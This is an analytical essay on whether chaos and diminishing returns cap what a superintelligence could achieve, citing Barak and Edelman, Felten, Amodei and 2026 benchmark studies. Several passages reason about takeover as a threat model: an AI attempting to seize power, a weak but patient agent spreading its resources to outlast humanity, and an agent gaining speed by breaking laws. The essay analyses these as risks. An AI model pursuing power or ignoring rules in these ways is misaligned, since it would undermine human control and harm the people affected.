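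They also argue that most discussions make the wrong comparison. People will have AI engineers and advisers of their own, so the question is whether a company run entirely by AI would outperform one with a human boss and AI staff. If replacing the human boss with an AI adds little, the all-AI company has no decisive advantage.

The Swedish data they cite come from tests that men took on entering the army, matched to the jobs they later held.

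| Occupation | Average score | Standard deviations above the mean |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 7.4 | 1.2 |
| Economists | 7.0 | 1.0 |
| Lawyers and judges | 6.8 | 0.9 |
| Political scientists | 6.8 | 0.9 |
| Chief executives, 250 or more employees | 6.7 | 0.85 |
| Members of parliament | 6.4 | 0.7 |
| Mayors | 6.2 | 0.6 |
| Chief executives, 25 to 249 employees | 6.2 | 0.6 |
| Chief executives, 10 to 24 employees | 5.8 | 0.4 |

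The heads of the largest companies earned about three times as much as doctors, so employers clearly valued them. Barak and Edelman reason that if processing information quickly were the key to leadership, leaders would come from the top 0.1% of scores, about three standard deviations above the mean.

AI Impacts objects that leaders may also need charisma, and this objection is strong even if charisma and intelligence don't trade off. Suppose a company needs ten unrelated, equally valuable qualities and picks the best of 10,000 candidates. On average, the winner will be only about 1.2 standard deviations above the mean in each quality. Chief executives would therefore look only moderately clever even if intelligence had no diminishing returns. An AI's designers might be able to improve all ten qualities together.

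In the same table, chief executives of larger companies scored higher than those of smaller ones, which fits the argument poorly. Running a large company presumably involves longer plans and more people than running a small one, so by Barak and Edelman's reasoning intelligence should matter less there. The pattern may arise because larger companies can be more selective, but in that case they seem to be selecting for intelligence.

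AI Impacts adds that how chaotic or complex a situation is matters as well as how far ahead a plan reaches. A reader's comment on the essay gives the example of the Poincaré conjecture, a famous problem about three-dimensional shapes. The mathematician Richard Hamilton outlined a way to prove it long before anyone knew whether the approach would work, and Grigori Perelman eventually turned the outline into a proof. Their work took decades, but the length of the plan did not make it hopeless, because the problem stayed the same and each solid result remained true.

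Chess gives some idea of how long people with AI assistants might keep up with AI working alone. In the 1990s and 2000s, a person working with a chess program could consistently beat a program playing alone. Barak and Edelman note that there seem to have been no major tournaments for such teams since the program AlphaZero appeared, presumably because the person no longer contributed anything. Business is much less predictable than chess, so human judgement might remain useful for longer. But if a company's AI staff could finish a month's work in an hour, they would spend most of their time waiting for their human boss to decide what to do next.

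### An argument that would also rule out people

People have built cities and cured diseases by relying on the regular parts of the world, so chaos does not rule out successful planning. A critic who claims that a superintelligence could do little better than people would need to show that people have already found nearly all the useful regularities, and that what remains is chaos that nobody could predict, control or avoid.

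Nobody has shown that these limits would stop a superintelligence from outperforming humanity, and history gives the idea little support. Barak and Edelman estimate that since the scientific revolution, economic output has grown about 10,000-fold, and the distances people can measure in space have grown a trillion-fold. People made these advances with much the same brains as hunter-gatherers, whose weather was just as chaotic as ours. A hunter-gatherer who concluded from the weather that there was little left to discover would have been very wrong. Critics who argue from these limits today also have to account for the discoveries that people are still making.

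Barak and Edelman instead conclude from the same history that people were not held back by a lack of individual intelligence, since brains hardly changed. Newton got further than Archimedes because he could build on the work of more people. This is a good reason not to expect extraordinary achievements from a single brilliant mind that starts without other people's knowledge. It applies much less to an AI that has read most of what people have written and can pass each discovery to millions of copies of itself.

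Another reader of Barak and Edelman's essay pointed out that an AI needs only one long-term strategy that people can't match to gain a large advantage, while Barak and Edelman have to argue that no such strategy exists. Because they describe their claims as likely rather than proved, this doesn't refute them, but it does make their confident title hard to defend.

### Small advantages in many contests

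*Limits of the Technological Singularity* (2020) argues that a superintelligence would be only slightly better than people at planning, based partly on a chess experiment. The program Stockfish repeatedly chose a move in each of 100 half-finished games, doubling the number of positions it searched each time. Once it was searching about half a million positions, another doubling changed its choice only about 5% of the time. The paper interprets this as diminishing returns, but also notes that a player who finds a better move 5% of the time, and never plays a worse one, will win 60% to 70% of games.

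Even smaller advantages can add up. Imagine an agent with a 52% chance of winning each of 1,000 independent contests, such as trades or bids for contracts. It will win 520 on average, with a standard deviation of

√(1,000 × 0.52 × 0.48) ≈ 15.8

The agent misses a majority only if it wins at least 20 fewer contests than it does on average, which happens about one time in ten. So it has about a 90% chance of winning most of the contests, even though each one is close to a coin toss. The table uses odd numbers of contests to rule out ties.

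| Number of contests | Chance of winning most of them |
|---|---|
| 1 | 52% |
| 11 | 55% |
| 101 | 66% |
| 1,001 | 90% |
| 10,001 | 99.997% |

A slight advantage matters little when there are few contests. A war or an attempt to seize power may happen only once, so an agent that was slightly better at such things would have little reason to be confident of winning.

It also shrinks when the outcomes depend on shared luck. A recession that ruins one of the agent's investments will probably damage the others too. If the results of any two contests have a correlation of just 0.01, the chance of winning most of 1,001 contests falls from 90% to about 65%. Even an unlimited number of contests would raise it only to about 66%, assuming that the shared luck follows a bell curve.

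A large head start can matter more than skill. In the board game Go, a stronger player often lets a weaker one place several extra stones before play begins. With enough extra stones, the weaker player wins, because the game ends before the stronger player's better moves can make up the difference. People would have a similar advantage over a new superintelligence, since they already control nearly all the world's factories, land and weapons.

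The number of contests then becomes very important. An agent that wins 52% of the time gains an average of 40 wins on its opponent over 1,000 contests. If the opponent started 100 wins ahead, it would still be ahead after 1,000 contests about 97% of the time. After 10,000 contests, the agent would be ahead about 99.9% of the time.

This assumes that the agent survives its early losses. Suppose it risks one unit of its resources on each contest, has the same 52% chance of winning, and faces an opponent with almost unlimited resources. If it starts with one unit, it has only an 8% chance of never running out. With ten units, the chance is 55%, and with 50 it is 98%. A weak but patient agent would therefore benefit from dividing its resources into small stakes, and people have the best chance of stopping it while it still has few resources.

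### How quickly do the returns fall?

In the 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, proposed asking how much extra intelligence helps and what limits an agent that already has plenty of it. Economists ask a similar question when they estimate how much more a business would produce with one more worker or machine. For example, an air force that has run out of planes gains little from hiring more pilots.

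The essay names several such constraints. Experiments on cells and animals take time, however clever the experimenter is. Some questions need data that nobody has collected. Laws and institutions slow progress, and physics sets limits. Amodei also includes chaos. He expects even a very powerful AI to predict a typical chaotic system only slightly further ahead than people and computers can now.

Amodei nevertheless predicted that AI could achieve 50 to 100 years of progress in biology within 5 to 10 years. This roughly tenfold speedup is possible only if unavoidable waiting makes up no more than about a tenth of the time the work would otherwise take. If a ten-year project includes one year of waiting for experiments that nobody can speed up, unlimited intelligence could make it at most ten times faster. With five years of such waiting, the project could go at most twice as fast. Amodei thought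 that AI would gradually find ways around many of the constraints, such as by designing experiments that give quicker answers.

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, cite this kind of prediction as an example of the belief that superintelligence will easily overcome such bottlenecks. That is a little unfair to Amodei, who spends pages of his essay on them. He and they disagree mainly about how long the bottlenecks will last. Kapoor and colleagues expect the speed at which AI transforms society to depend more on how fast people and organisations change than on progress in AI itself.

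Most of these constraints also slow people down. A human biologist has to wait for the same cells to grow, so the wait doesn't reduce an AI's advantage over the biologist. Laws are different because an agent can disobey them. An agent that ignored the rules on medical trials could move faster than any competitor that followed them.

The computer scientist Ed Felten applied diminishing returns to AI that designs better AI, in a post for Princeton CITP, the university's centre for information technology policy. For more than 30 years, computers and chess algorithms improved exponentially, but the programs' Elo ratings, the standard measure of skill at chess, rose along a nearly straight line. Felten found it plausible that designing machines works the same way. In that case, a machine's intelligence *I* would grow at a rate proportional to its own logarithm:

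d*I*/d*T* = *k* ln *I*

where *T* is time and *k* is a constant. After a long time, *I* is roughly proportional to *T* ln *T*. Between time 100 and time 1,000, it grows about 15-fold, compared with tenfold for a straight line. If the growth rate were proportional to *I* itself, the increase would be exponential.

Felten's model was meant to counter the claim that self-improvement must lead to an explosion, and it is a good argument against that claim. It is less reassuring about the eventual gap between machines and people. On the Elo scale, a player with a 100-point lead should score 64% against the opponent. A 400-point lead raises this to 91%, and an 800-point lead to 99%. Each further 400 points multiplies the odds by ten. The progress that looks slow as a straight line on Felten's chart was therefore enough for chess programs to go from losing to the best human players to beating them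 almost every time.

Walsh also considered a harsher case, in which each improvement is half the size of the one before. If the first adds 50% to a machine's intelligence, the next adds 25%, then 12.5%, and the total never reaches twice the starting level. But this ceiling depends on the size of the first improvement. If the first made the machine ten times as intelligent, the later ones would bring it to nearly 19 times its starting level. Walsh expected AI to surpass human intelligence within 30 or 40 years, and doubted only that its intelligence would then grow exponentially.

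Slower growth would give people more time to notice problems and respond, but it would not keep them ahead of the machine. A cap on the machine's abilities would not make it safe either, because an agent far short of omnipotence could still do enormous harm.

### Proofs and office work in 2026

If chaos were the main obstacle for AI, AI should do best in fields where chaos plays no part, and mathematics is the clearest example. A small error in a weather forecast grows, but a computer can check every step of a formal proof, so a proof with a million steps can be as reliable as one with ten. A mathematical problem also stays the same while someone works on it.

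AI has indeed gone furthest there. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model of that name scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a test of research-level mathematics. The model has also helped solve long-standing open problems. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, reports that the model set a record of 170 on Epoch AI's index of mathematical ability. It scored 164 on the index for software engineering, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 at 167.

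Open-ended work is harder for current models. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, gave AI systems tasks that Epoch AI's staff do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research projects. They judged the results by the standards they apply to people. The two highest-scoring systems, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 65% on average.

In a second round in November, Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models, and none met the standard for an employee on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82%, although the two are roughly tied on Epoch AI's general index. In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and had trouble picking out the most important findings. They also preferred their own work to better work by people.

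Kapoor and colleagues describe a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and its performance on open-ended ones. Chaos is probably not the cause, because designing a chart or planning a study doesn't require predicting a chaotic system. The models missed a standard that Epoch AI's employees meet, so they fell short of human performance and were far from the limit of what any intelligence could do. If the October and November scores are comparable, the best result rose by 17 points in about three weeks.

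Lack of feedback is a more likely explanation. Developers can train a model on millions of mathematical problems because a program can mark the answers, but nobody can easily mark a million research plans. Barak and Edelman noted that training also gets harder as tasks get longer. If each step has a 1% chance of leading to a dead end, an untrained system will complete a 500-step task less than 1% of the time, so it will have few successes to learn from.

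Shanteau's parole officers had a similar problem, and it might slow a superintelligence too. The superintelligence could learn from historical records and run many short trials at once, but it would still have to wait ten years to know for certain how a new ten-year policy had turned out.
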